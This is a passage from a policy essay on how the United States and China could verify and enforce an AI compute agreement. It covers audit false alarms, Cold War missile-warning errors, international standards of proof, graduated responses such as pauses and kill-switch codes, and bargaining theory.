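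The threshold falls much further if a government expects to lose its compute anyway. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side tries to strike first because it fears the other is about to. Suppose Washington believes there is a 90% chance that Beijing will soon destroy American compute whatever Washington does. Striking first then gives up only the remaining 10% chance of keeping it, so the expected loss from acting falls to a tenth of *L*, and the threshold falls from, say, 50% to 5%. Fear of an attack can therefore do more to cause destruction than any reading. The formula also assumes a government must strike now or never, though it can often wait a day for better evidence, and leaves out the value of the deal itself, which a mistaken attack would end.

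Still, the formula is useful because it shows what someone must believe to recommend an attack. An adviser who wants to act on a 20% suspicion is claiming that the harm would be more than five times the loss, and others can ask the adviser to justify that claim.

### What one alarm is worth

Officials also need an estimate of *p*, and they cannot get one from a failed audit alone. The figures in the following example are illustrative, since nobody has measured such a system's error rates.

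Suppose that American officials initially think there is a 1% chance that the data centre in Canada is breaking the rules. The audit system raises an alarm at 95% of data centres that break the rules and at 2% of those that comply. An alarm would raise the chance that the Canadian data centre is cheating to only about 32%, because that chance was so low to begin with.

Of 10,000 data centres in the same position, 100 would be cheating, and 95 of those would set off alarms. The other 9,900 would be honest, but 2% of them, or 198, would set off alarms too. Only 95 of the 293 alarms would be true, so one alarm raises the chance of a violation from 1% to about 32%.

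Suppose a second device with the same error rates checks each alarm. If its mistakes are independent of the first device's, it will also raise an alarm for about 90 of the 95 true alarms but only about 4 of the 198 false ones. When both devices raise an alarm, the chance of a violation is therefore about 96%.

But some causes of false alarms might affect both devices. If half of the first device's false alarms would also set off the second, 99 of the 198 would remain after the check, alongside the 90 true ones. The chance of a violation would then be only about 48%. Adding more devices with the same weakness would not remove those 99 false alarms, and there would be at most 95 true ones, so the probability could never exceed 49%.

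Statisticians express the difference as a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the accusation is true than if it is false. For the first alarm, the ratio is 95% divided by 2%, or 47.5. An independent second alarm multiplies that ratio by another 47.5. A second alarm that shares half of the first one's errors multiplies it by only 95% divided by 50%, or 1.9. Independence therefore matters much more than the number of devices.

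The three sets of computers in the sealed audit room come from different parties, but they all receive identical data, so their results are less independent than they may seem. If a technician recorded the wrong software version, all three could report a mismatch, and their agreement would be little stronger evidence than a single result. An alarm from the power meters would add much more, because the software version would hardly affect their readings. But the meters would not be fully independent either. If the technician had entered the wrong job altogether, both the audit and the meters could contradict the declaration.

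Requiring two alarms would also miss more violations. One device would miss 5% of them, while a rule requiring alarms from two independent devices would miss about 10%. A cheat would need to fool only the weaker device.

The result also depends heavily on what officials believed before the first alarm.

| Estimate before any alarm | After one alarm | After two independent alarms | After two alarms, if half of the false ones are shared |
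|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 69% | 8% |
| 1% | 32% | 96% | 48% |
| 10% | 84% | 99.6% | 91% |

After a single alarm, a suspicious official and a trusting one could reasonably put the probability of a violation as far apart as 84% and 5%. Chinese leaders, who usually know whether they ordered a violation, would be outraged by the suspicious official's reaction or pretend to be. Two independent alarms raise even the trusting official's estimate to 69%. Two alarms with shared causes leave the officials slightly further apart than one alarm did, at 91% and 8%, so independent evidence is also the most likely to settle a disagreement.

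### False warnings of nuclear attack

During the Cold War, American and Soviet officers had minutes to judge alarms that were nearly always false. In the United States, this was the job of NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command. Two senators investigated its mistakes, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), explains how the officers made their decisions.

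When satellites or radars picked up something that might be a missile, duty officers at four command posts held a conference to compare what they could see. If the NORAD commander thought the threat might be real, a second conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A third kind of conference would have included the president. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences on harmless events and 147 on possible threats to North America, none of which turned out to be an attack. Only four conferences led to the second stage, by the senators' count, and none led to the third. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors, counts five at the second stage because it includes a repeat of one incident.

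On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens displayed a massive Soviet missile attack. Test software that simulated such an attack had somehow fed its data into the live warning system. Ten fighter aircraft took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without him on board. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, officers checked the raw satellite data and contacted the radar stations within minutes, and found no sign of an attack from either. Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that some officers were sceptical from the start because tensions with Moscow were low. They had in effect begun with a low estimate of the chance of an attack and then looked for independent evidence.

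The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Americans replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which publishes the correspondence. Brezhnev had a point, because launching aircraft as a precaution can look like preparation for war. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether one false alarm could cause another as each side reacted to the other's precautions, and an official would not rule it out.

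At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, screens at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. A 46-cent chip at NORAD had failed and was replacing some of the zeros with 2s in a routine message about the number of missiles launched.

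According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers recognised the error within minutes because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. Several command posts saw false missiles, but all the false numbers came through the same piece of equipment, so only the direct feeds from the sensors counted as separate evidence.

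The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a June memo to President Carter, traced three false warnings in two weeks to this equipment. After the second, engineers changed the software to recognise the fault if it recurred, but when it did three days later, the software did not identify it immediately. Defense Secretary Harold Brown also told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests. Since NORAD had this much trouble explaining a fault in its own equipment, a Chinese operator that cannot reproduce an audit failure is not necessarily lying.

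The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when tensions were much higher. Soviet aircraft had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month, killing 269 people. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm before radar could have shown whether missiles were coming. He reasoned that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. He later said he had never been sure. The sensors had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

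### Two kinds of sensor

The US military requires two different sources to confirm an incoming missile before it launches a retaliatory strike, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. American officers call this rule, their main safeguard, *dual phenomenology*. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine and radars track the missile itself, so sunlight on clouds might set off the satellites but would not affect the radars. China is now building a system that would let it retaliate before an enemy's missiles land, and the Jamestown Foundation warns that this system could produce the same kinds of false alarm. Chinese commanders may therefore have experience with false alarms before they enter an AI agreement.

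The American military applies different standards of proof to different warnings. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines a 2011 manual which states that designers can adjust the rate of false reports but never reduce it to zero. For an attack on the United States, the manual allows "little room for error". For short-range missiles fired at troops overseas, it puts speed first and allows more false reports, because the troops have little time to react. This follows the same reasoning as *L*/*D*, since sending soldiers to shelter over a false report does little harm, while a nuclear launch over one would be a catastrophe. An AI agreement could likewise allow minor, reversible steps on a single alarm and require much more evidence before anyone destroyed a data centre.

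The false alarms ended safely, but that does not prove that two sensors and sensible officers are enough. Secretary Brown came close to saying they were when he assured Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive discusses, was less confident. He thought officers might have reacted more strongly if a Soviet missile test had coincided with one of the false alarms, or if relations had been worse.

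AI readings would also be harder to judge than missile warnings in two respects. A missile warning proves true or false within about 30 minutes, the time an intercontinental missile takes to arrive, while a suspicious audit could remain unexplained for weeks. And in 1979 the Americans could check their own satellites and radars without Moscow's cooperation, whereas a verifier checking a data centre in Canada would need access to rooms, logs and staff that China controlled.

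Waiting may also be riskier under MACD than it was during the Cold War. The superpowers had submarines that could retaliate even after a successful surprise attack, so an officer who doubted a warning could wait without losing the ability to respond. Under MACD, a government acts preventively, and it may lose the chance if it waits too long. The nuclear cases are good evidence that independent sensors are valuable, but weaker evidence that waiting would be safe.

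### What an international court would demand

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, has never adopted a numerical standard of proof. It generally asks for stronger evidence when the charge is more serious.

The International Court of Justice's first case concerned two British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, killing more than 40 sailors. One of Britain's allegations was that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's help. The Court ruled in 1949 that such a grave charge required "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here". But it found that Albania must have known about the mines, since nobody could have laid them there without Albanian lookouts noticing. Because Albania controlled its coast, Britain could hardly obtain direct proof, so the Court allowed Britain to rely on inference as long as the inference left no room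 for reasonable doubt.

That principle would suit data centres, because China controls the building and the logs, while the United States has only a notice that a record failed. An adjudicator could leave the burden of proof on the United States but let it rely on inferences from circumstantial evidence, including China's failure to produce records it should have.

In a later case the Court examined attacks that had already taken place. In 1987 a missile hit an American-flagged tanker near Kuwait, and in 1988 a mine badly damaged an American warship in the Persian Gulf. The United States blamed Iran for both and destroyed Iranian oil platforms within days of each. In 2003 the Court held that the United States had not proved Iran's responsibility for the missile. American forces had found other mines nearby with Iranian serial numbers, but the Court called the evidence about the one that hit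 the warship "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained that her colleagues had never explained what standard the evidence had failed to meet.

The Court was more explicit in its 2007 judgment on Bosnia's accusation of genocide against Serbia, which said that charges of exceptional gravity need evidence that is "fully conclusive". Judges avoid turning such phrases into percentages, but if this one means about 95%, a government that applied it to MACD would be assuming that *L* was 95% of *D*. Few people who fear an intelligence explosion believe that the harm a government would hope to prevent is only about 5% greater than the loss it would accept.

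A court requires more proof as an accusation becomes more serious, but the *L*/*D* threshold falls as the danger becomes more serious. They differ because they serve different purposes. The Court decides whether to hold a state responsible for something that has usually already happened, and it can take years because the harm will not grow while the judges deliberate. A government facing an intelligence explosion wants to stop something before it happens, and delay may do as much harm as a mistake.

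MACD is meant both to reverse a dangerous build-up and to punish a cheat. One could reasonably demand something close to the Court's standard before declaring that China had cheated, and use *L*/*D* to decide whether an emergency justified destruction. An official could then honestly say, "We have not proved that you broke the agreement, but we cannot accept the risk." China would still lose its data centres and would probably find the distinction unconvincing.

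### A number fixed in advance, or a judgement at the time

The two governments could try to settle the matter beforehand by writing a numerical standard of evidence into the agreement. Because they would choose the number before anyone knew whose reading would be in dispute, neither could adjust it to suit itself. A known number would also be harder for a nervous president or a worried industry to argue away in a crisis. Davidson goes further and suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation, as a possible fix for leaders who lose their nerve.

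The Soviet Union came fairly close to automating such a decision. In the 1980s it developed Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for retaliating if an American attack killed its leaders. Under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the remaining missiles. Even Perimeter relied on officers to launch the rockets, and nuclear explosions are hard to mistake for anything else. Davidson's proposal would remove the people and rely on evidence that is much easier to misread.

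A further problem with a trigger based on probability is that the probability depends on how likely officials thought a violation was before the alarm. Washington and Beijing would have to write into a treaty how likely each thought the other was to cheat, and they would never agree on that. They might agree on a likelihood ratio, which engineers can estimate by testing the equipment. For example, the treaty could bar anyone from considering destruction unless the combined evidence is at least 1,000 times more probable under a violation than under honest operation. Evidence that just met this threshold would raise an initial estimate of 1% to about 91%, and one of 0.1% to about 50%.

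Tests measure only the failures the testers thought of or happened to encounter. No sensible test of NORAD's sensors, for example, would have estimated the chance that a simulated attack would appear on the live screens. An enemy can also study a fixed threshold and keep its violations just below it. A third country, or a faction within one of the governments, might try to set off the trigger deliberately.

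In 1980 and 1983, human judgement caught clues that a trigger counting missiles would have missed. The American officers noticed that the numbers made no sense, and Petrov noticed that five missiles were too few. Hart and Goldwater doubted that anyone could write a checklist for every situation, but they also asked whether the officers would have recognised a real attack after a series of meaningless alarms. A state planning to cheat on an AI agreement could exploit this weakness by producing harmless failures until its rival stopped paying attention.

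People judge evidence worst when they already want a particular answer. The officers who assessed the missile alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 had every reason to hope that the alarms were false. Political leaders deciding whether to cripple a rival might not share that hope. The states that attacked Iraq and Iran relied on their own reading of disputed evidence.

The most promising approach combines a fixed minimum of evidence with human judgment about whether to act. Under the American two-sensor rule, nobody may retaliate based on a report from only one kind of sensor, and if both kinds report an attack, the president still has to decide. An AI agreement could require alarms from two systems that measure different things and share no equipment, along with a minimum likelihood ratio established by joint tests. Named officials on each side would then have to judge whether the danger was great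 enough to justify acting.

Such a minimum would sometimes protect a cheat who had fooled one of the systems, and by 2040 the second alarm might come too late. It also could not physically stop a frightened government from acting on the first alarm. But that government would have to explain to its allies and its own officials why it had destroyed another country's data centres without the evidence it had agreed to require.

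## What could the two sides do before destruction?

The least disruptive response to a failed audit is to run it again. The two sides could take several other steps before destroying a data centre, but Plan A does not set them out. The closest thing to a list is an appendix by Baker and colleagues on how a verifier should act on inconclusive evidence. It covers AI agreements in general, not one backed by MACD, and gives each step only a paragraph. The table combines their steps with others that Plan A and MIRI's texts mention or make possible, ordered roughly from least to most disruptive.

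| Step | Who bears most of the cost | Time needed | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the audit on both sides' machines | Hardly anyone | Hours | Baker and colleagues |
| Repeat it on a neutral party's machines | Hardly anyone | Hours, if the machines are already in the sealed room | MIRI's monitoring design |
| Ask the owner to explain | Hardly anyone | Days | Baker and colleagues |
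| Focused investigation | The verifier and the owner | Days or weeks | Baker and colleagues |
| Inspectors on site | The owner, which may lose secrets | A day to get in, then days or weeks | MIRI's draft treaty |
| Precautionary pause | The owner and its customers | Minutes to begin | Baker and colleagues |
| Sanctions | Both economies | Months to have much effect | Plan A |
| Reversible shutdown by the rival | The owner and its customers | Hours or days, depending on the design | Inference from Plan A's kill switch |

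The day for admitting inspectors comes from the draft treaty. The other times are estimates.

### Running the audit again

A second run can readily expose a one-off glitch in the auditing computers. It is less useful against a mistake in China's logs, because the audit will repeat the mistake and fail again. Many chatbots, for instance, choose their words partly at random, so auditors need the seed, the starting number that the software used. Some models also send each request to one of several specialised parts, and the choice can depend on which other requests arrive at the same time. If the log omits the seed or the other requests, the audit may fail every time, even if China kept the log honestly.

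Random hardware errors are unlikely to explain a run of failures. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of memory errors, and the higher estimate was up to 30 errors per billion device-hours. At that rate, MIRI's example fleet of 200,000 chips would have about one error a week. Even if the true rate were a hundred times higher, a daily sample of 10,000 from 17 billion requests would almost never include one affected by a one-off error. A faulty machine that corrupts thousands of answers is a more plausible explanation, and engineers can look for one.

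Nobody can repeat an audit after the data are gone. To protect customers, Baker and colleagues suggest that owners might keep records for only a few days, particularly when nothing looks wrong. They estimate that storage adds only around 0.01% to the cost of running the model. An agreement could therefore allow routine deletion but forbid it at any site under dispute.

### Looking more closely

If the second run fails too, the verifier can ask for an explanation. Baker and colleagues note that studies of arms control recommend a permanent commission for such questions. The American-Soviet commission was of little use once Moscow had something to hide, but a state has little reason to lie about most faulty log entries.

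In a *focused investigation*, the verifier applies its usual methods more intensively to one suspicious site or group of employees. It might audit more records, interview more staff or assign more analysts. Similarly, the IAEA sometimes recounts all the nuclear material at a facility, which is slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues see some benefit in the expense because it gives the owner a reason to keep accurate logs. However, a hostile verifier could also use these investigations to burden the owner.

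The next step is to reveal more than a pass or a fail. A few kilobytes of output might show what went wrong, but might also leak an algorithm or customers' data. After that, people could examine the records directly. Baker and colleagues would begin with the owner's employees, who may already have access, and let the verifier's staff read the code only if earlier steps failed, since that would end the code's confidentiality.

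### Who pays for a pause

In a *precautionary pause*, the owner switches off some or all of the suspected compute until the investigation is over. Baker and colleagues reserve this for extreme cases. A pause would assure the verifier that no violation was continuing on the declared machines, but it would have a high economic cost and do nothing about an undeclared data centre. Engineers would first have to copy the chips' working memory, because switching off the power would erase what may be the best evidence of what the chips were doing.

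The cost of a pause depends on how many chips it covers. Baker and colleagues price renting an H100 chip at $2 an hour, so pausing 200,000 of them would cost about $10 million a day in lost rent. Customers whose businesses stopped would lose more. Pausing 40 million such chips, a fifth of the world's stock in the AI Futures Project's scenario for 2029, would cost nearly $2 billion a day at the same price. A government could reasonably ask for the smaller pause on fairly weak evidence, but hardly for the larger one.

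The accused bears nearly all of this harm, which invites abuse. Demanding a pause would barely hurt the accuser, unlike destruction under MACD. Washington could demand one just before a Chinese company launched a new product, or so often that customers moved to an American service that stayed on. Even an honest verifier could do a lot of damage. At the failure rate assumed earlier, a compliant site would have 18 or more failures by chance on about five days a year. If each of those days led to a week's pause, the site would be off for about 35 days a year.

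None of the proposals includes a way to prevent this. A yearly quota, like the draft treaty's limit of 20 challenge inspections, would help. The accuser could also pay compensation if investigators found nothing, although that would reward an owner who had hidden the evidence well. A matching pause looks more promising. If Washington wanted 200,000 Chinese chips in Canada switched off, it would have to switch off 200,000 of its own in Mongolia. The accuser would then lose computing power immediately, whatever the verdict, and could not pull ahead while its rival was stopped. But a matching pause would do less harm to the country that depends less on AI.

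### Sanctions and partial penalties

The tariffs and other pressure that Kokotajlo expects governments to use would come too slowly to stop a violation in progress and are better suited to punishing one afterwards. The United States also already restricts China's access to chips for competitive reasons. In November 2026 it tightened those limits and extended them to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The more of these controls the United States uses before any agreement, the fewer it can threaten later, and the harder it will be to convince China that a new one is a response to a failed audit.

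Some states may cheat through a series of small violations that each have an innocent explanation. Baker and colleagues suggest deterring them by imposing part of a penalty, or the full penalty with some probability. If each ambiguous incident carried a one-in-five chance of the full penalty, a state that planned ten of them would have only an 11% chance of escaping it every time. Unfortunately, an honest state with ten unexplained faults would face the same odds.

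### Using the kill switch by degrees

Kokotajlo proposes the kill switch only as a last resort, but his description of it to 80,000 Hours also suggests a milder use. Each American code that keeps Chinese chips running could cover particular chips for a limited time. If Washington stopped sending codes to one site, the chips there would stop when their last codes ran out. New codes could restart them, provided that engineers had not designed them to lock permanently. Washington could also stop a tenth of the chips at a site, or slow them all down.

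Of all the steps short of force, this is the only one that stops the machines without the owner's cooperation.

The designers would have to decide how long each code lasted. Suppose, for illustration, that one renewal in 10,000 fails. With hourly codes, a site would need 8,760 renewals a year and would shut down by accident nearly once a year. With weekly codes, it would shut down by accident about once every 190 years, but its chips could run for up to a week after Washington decided to stop them. A sensible compromise might be to send a new code every hour and make each one valid for a day. A short network fault would then not shut the site down, though a lost key or a clerk's mistake still could.

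A missed renewal would stop the chips just as a sanction would, so Chinese officials would have to guess whether the cause was a fault, a pause or the start of an attack. They might retaliate by withholding the codes for American chips in Mongolia. The agreement could reduce this danger by requiring notice before any deliberate suspension and by treating a stoppage without notice as an error. A neutral party could hold emergency codes to restart the machines.

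Baker and colleagues advise requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through a tool that also does verification. That is awkward in a deal between two rivals, because China would never approve a suspension of its own chips. One solution would be to let chips run on codes from any two of three parties: the United States, China and a neutral state. Washington would then have to persuade the neutral state before it could stop any chips. But China and the neutral state could also keep the chips running through a real emergency, so Washington would probably insist on keeping its own switch as a last resort.

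### How much time there is

If Kokotajlo is right that progress that takes a year in 2029 might take only a month in 2033, a three-week investigation would use about 6% of the time available in 2029 but 70% in 2033. Davidson estimates that the same progress would take two weeks in 2033, in which case the investigation would end a week too late.

Faster auditing helps only up to a point. Baker and colleagues observe that a verifier can usually detect a violation several times sooner by spending about that many times as much, but that saving a few hours may not matter if requests for clarification and political discussions still take days. In a 2026 report on automated AI research, IFP, a Washington think tank, asks how much time policymakers would have to make decisions if capabilities kept growing exponentially, but does not answer the question.

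Switching off machines is the most direct way to gain time. The AI Futures Project's rule is that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast. Under that rule, if China had to switch off 90% of its compute, a process that would have taken a month would take five. Switching off 99% would stretch it to about two years, while switching off only half would gain less than three weeks. The rule is an extrapolation and could be badly wrong for very large or very small amounts of compute. If it holds, a single data centre with 1% of a country's compute is much less dangerous than the headline estimates suggest, because those estimates assume that the cheating side uses all its compute.

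In 2029, the two governments could start with the least expensive steps and pause the machines only if the investigation went badly. By 2033, if they suspected a violation across much of a country's compute, they would have to pause the machines first and investigate while they were off. The agreement would need to set this order in advance, since an owner is unlikely to accept the most expensive step first during a dispute.

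### What channels exist now

The United States and China have started to talk about AI, but not about anything as demanding as verification. They met in Geneva in 2024, but the talks stalled. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to talks between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September they established a regular dialogue and, in the words of both governments' statements, "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

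US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes reports in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel or what will happen after an alert.

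Each country is meant to use the channel to warn the other about serious incidents with its own models. A disputed reading would instead require messages from the accuser to the accused. A useful message would identify the failed records, state which step the sender was requesting and set a deadline for the answer. Washington and Moscow have exchanged arms control notices in standard formats since the late 1980s, through centres staffed day and night. Beijing would also have to be willing to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defense secretary.

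Specialists disagree about how much the talks should attempt. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a modest exchange of technical practices, with no negotiations and no discussion of export controls. It recommends sending technical experts along with senior officials. IFP would also use the dialogue to prepare verification measures, and wants an American consortium to build a fully verifiable data centre. The cautious approach is more likely to keep the talks going, but it would not produce an agreed failure rate or a format for complaints, and negotiators could not invent those during a crisis. Both camps might accept a test site where engineers from the two countries measure failure rates, since this would not commit either government to a treaty.

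The presidents are further apart than their officials. When they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). AsiaOne, citing Bessent, reports that they agreed humans should be involved in any major military action. That agreement would rule out Davidson's suggestion of AI systems that bomb data centres without human approval, but it is less clear whether it would cover a program that stopped renewing codes.

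### A dispute from start to finish

Suppose that in 2033 the United States and China have agreed on most of the steps above, and the United States audits 10,000 records a day at China's data centre in Canada. About ten records a day normally fail for innocent reasons, but one Monday about twenty fail.

| Day | What happens | What Washington knows | What Beijing knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 20 records fail | The number of failures and which records they were | What the records contain |
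| Tuesday | 20 more fail, and all 40 fail again on every party's machines | Neither luck nor a passing glitch is likely | Engineers installed a software update on Sunday |
| Wednesday | China blames the update, and auditors re-run the 40 records with corrected settings; 8 pass | The update explains some of the failures | What the other 32 records contain |
| Thursday | The United States audits ten times as many records, and 160 fail | Most of the extra failures come from one group of racks | A government ministry rents those racks |
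| Friday | Washington asks for inspectors | China has a day to admit them | What the inspectors would find, if the ministry has been honest with its leaders |
| Saturday | China refuses, citing state secrets | China is hiding something, which may or may not be a violation | The same as on Friday |

On Monday, Washington has little reason to worry, because chance alone would produce a day that bad slightly more than once a year. If Tuesday is as bad, the odds against two such days in a row by chance are about 19,000 to one, so something must have changed.

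Wednesday's re-run is an easy test of China's explanation and the most useful step in the procedure. If the update caused the whole increase, about 20 of the 40 records should pass with the corrected settings, and the other 20 would be the usual failures. Only 8 pass, so 32 still fail. If the update explained the whole increase, 32 or more would fail by chance about once in 120 tries, so China's explanation looks incomplete but isn't ruled out. China cannot tamper with this test, because the Americans have held the hashes of all 40 records since before the dispute began.

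China could also run a weaker test by removing the update from half of its machines to see whether the failures stopped on those machines. But if it had a secret project, it could move the work to the machines that still had the update, and the update would appear to be causing the failures.

In Thursday's larger sample of 100,000 records, about 100 should fail, and chance would practically never produce 160 failures. Washington still can't tell from this what the ministry is doing. A weapons laboratory running permitted but secret calculations and a team training a forbidden model might both use unusual software that fails audits, and both would want to keep inspectors out.

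Until Friday the procedure needs very little goodwill, since China only has to supply the recorded data. Inspectors, however, need China to let them in, and if it refuses, the investigation stalls. A precautionary pause would also require China's consent.

Washington could then withhold the codes for those racks alone until inspectors got in. China would no longer gain time by refusing, and neither side would have to admit or prove anything. Canada might take the cruder step of cutting off the site's electricity, though backup generators could keep the machines running for a while. The racks might stay off for months with the question unanswered, much as North Korea's reactor stayed shut while nobody knew how much plutonium was missing.

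That outcome would be tolerable if the problem were confined to those racks. If they held a ten-thousandth of China's compute, the AI Futures Project's rule implies that an intelligence explosion there would take 625 times as long as one using all of that compute, or about 24 years instead of two weeks. Washington would mainly fear that the racks were part of a larger, hidden effort. It could test that by auditing ten times as many records at every other Chinese data centre, which would take a day or two and need no inspectors.

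If those audits came back normal, Washington would have time to keep arguing. If China refused them as well, or if failures were rising everywhere, about one of Davidson's two weeks would have passed. Washington could withhold the codes for all of China's new data centres, but Beijing would probably stop American data centres in reply. If the chips in Canada kept running because someone had disabled the switch, Washington would have to decide whether to send in troops.

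## Would either side carry out the threat if they still disagreed?

If the racks in Canada keep running, Washington can back down, go on bargaining, or destroy China's new data centres and lose its own. China's leaders know whether they cheated, but American officials have only the failed audits and China's refusal to admit inspectors to go on. A very simple model shows how the two governments could destroy compute that both would rather have kept, and how a real violation could go unpunished.

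### The accusation as a game

China moves first, by complying or cheating. An audit then fails, and Washington asks to send inspectors, whom China admits or turns away. Washington then chooses how to respond. Suppose that destruction would cost the United States $10 trillion and a secret Chinese intelligence explosion $20 trillion. Bargaining costs $1 trillion in concessions and stops a real violation half the time. These figures are again invented. The table gives the average American loss in trillions of dollars.

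| Washington's choice | If China complied | If China cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Back down | 0 | 20 |
| Bargain | 1 | 11 |
| Destroy | 10 | 10 |

Washington should bargain if it thinks the probability of a violation is between 10% and 90%, destroy its rival's compute if the probability is higher, and back down if it is lower. If it couldn't bargain, it should destroy the compute whenever it thought a violation more likely than not. At 60%, for example, bargaining costs $7 trillion on average, compared with $10 trillion for destroying the compute and $12 trillion for backing down.

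This result depends on the talks having a fair chance of success. If they would stop only one violation in ten, bargaining would never do better than the best alternative. Their chance of success depends partly on time, and the two sides may have more than Davidson's two weeks for 2033. On the Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo guessed that ten times the compute would make progress about three times as fast, rather than Davidson's five. A year-long explosion would then take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. A reader of the Forethought essay objects that more chips cannot shorten every step. If an experiment takes a week to give a result, researchers have to wait. To make a year's progress in a day, they would have to find a way around nearly every such delay at once.

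### Why an innocent state might refuse inspectors

If China refused an American request for inspections, the refusal would be weak evidence of cheating if many innocent states would also refuse. Suppose American officials think there is a 50% chance that China is cheating, and that 90% of cheats and 60% of innocent states would refuse inspectors. A refusal should then raise their estimate only to 60%. If just 5% of innocent states would refuse, it should raise their estimate to about 95%.

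Innocent states have good reasons to refuse inspection. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian AI are closely entangled and often work identically. Inspectors could hardly check one without seeing the other, so monitoring would intrude on both military and commercial secrets. The ministry renting the racks in Canada might be doing permitted weapons research that it would never show Americans.

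An agreement can make refusals more informative by making inspections less risky for a side that has complied. If China refused an audit in the sealed room, which reveals almost nothing, Washington could reasonably draw a stronger conclusion than if China refused inspectors who could take notes.

The game also assumes China's leaders know the truth about their own side, but they may not. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo worries that smuggling could leave even Beijing unable to locate all its chips. Chinese officials might honestly say they didn't know where the missing chips were, and Americans would assume the officials had hidden them in a secret project.

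### Why bargaining can fail

The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational governments fight wars that are costly to both sides. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth $100 billion. The stronger would win a war 80% of the time, and fighting would cost each country $10 billion. War is then worth $70 billion on average to the stronger country and $10 billion to the weaker. Both would be better off with a peaceful split that gave the stronger country between $70 billion and $90 billion of the territory.

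In such a bargain under MACD, China would stop whatever it is doing on the racks, the United States would offer something in return, and both would keep their data centres. Fearon gives two main reasons why governments might still fail to agree.

One problem is that each government has private information and a motive to misrepresent it. A president who would never destroy China's data centres has as much reason to threaten it as one who would, so Beijing can't judge from the threat alone whether it is serious. Fearon's example is July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Chinese explanations are hard to trust for the same reason. If Washington treated China more gently whenever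 China blamed a disputed reading on a software update, China would blame an update whether or not there had been one.

A signal is convincing only if a bluffer would lose too much by sending it. Governments therefore mobilise troops or stake their reputations in public, but Fearon warns that such steps can raise the risk of war. Moving American troops towards the Chinese data centres in Canada would demonstrate resolve but also look like the start of a seizure.

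An innocent state can signal its innocence more safely by switching off the suspected machines itself. If China paused 200,000 chips for two weeks, it would lose about $134 million in rent at $2 an hour per chip, but it would reveal no secrets. If China were cheating, it would be much less willing to pause, because it would lose its chance to reach superintelligence first. The signal fails if the real project is running somewhere else.

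Sometimes a government cannot safely reveal the truth, even when the truth would help it. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Japanese leaders knew that their forces were much better than the Russians believed. They might have won concessions by explaining how they expected to win, but that would have helped Russia prepare. A Chinese ministry with a secret weapon design would face a similar choice about whether to admit inspectors.

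Fearon's other explanation is that governments cannot always make believable promises. He imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. The same problem can cause a preventive war. A state that will be stronger next year cannot credibly promise not to demand more then, so its rival may attack now, while it still has a good chance of winning.

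If China were cheating, it could promise to share the benefits of superintelligence, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it had superintelligence. Washington could promise leniency in return for a confession, but the confession would give Washington the proof it had lacked, and a later president might use it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay applying Fearon's theory to AI, treats unenforceable promises as the more serious of the two difficulties and argues that they contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence.

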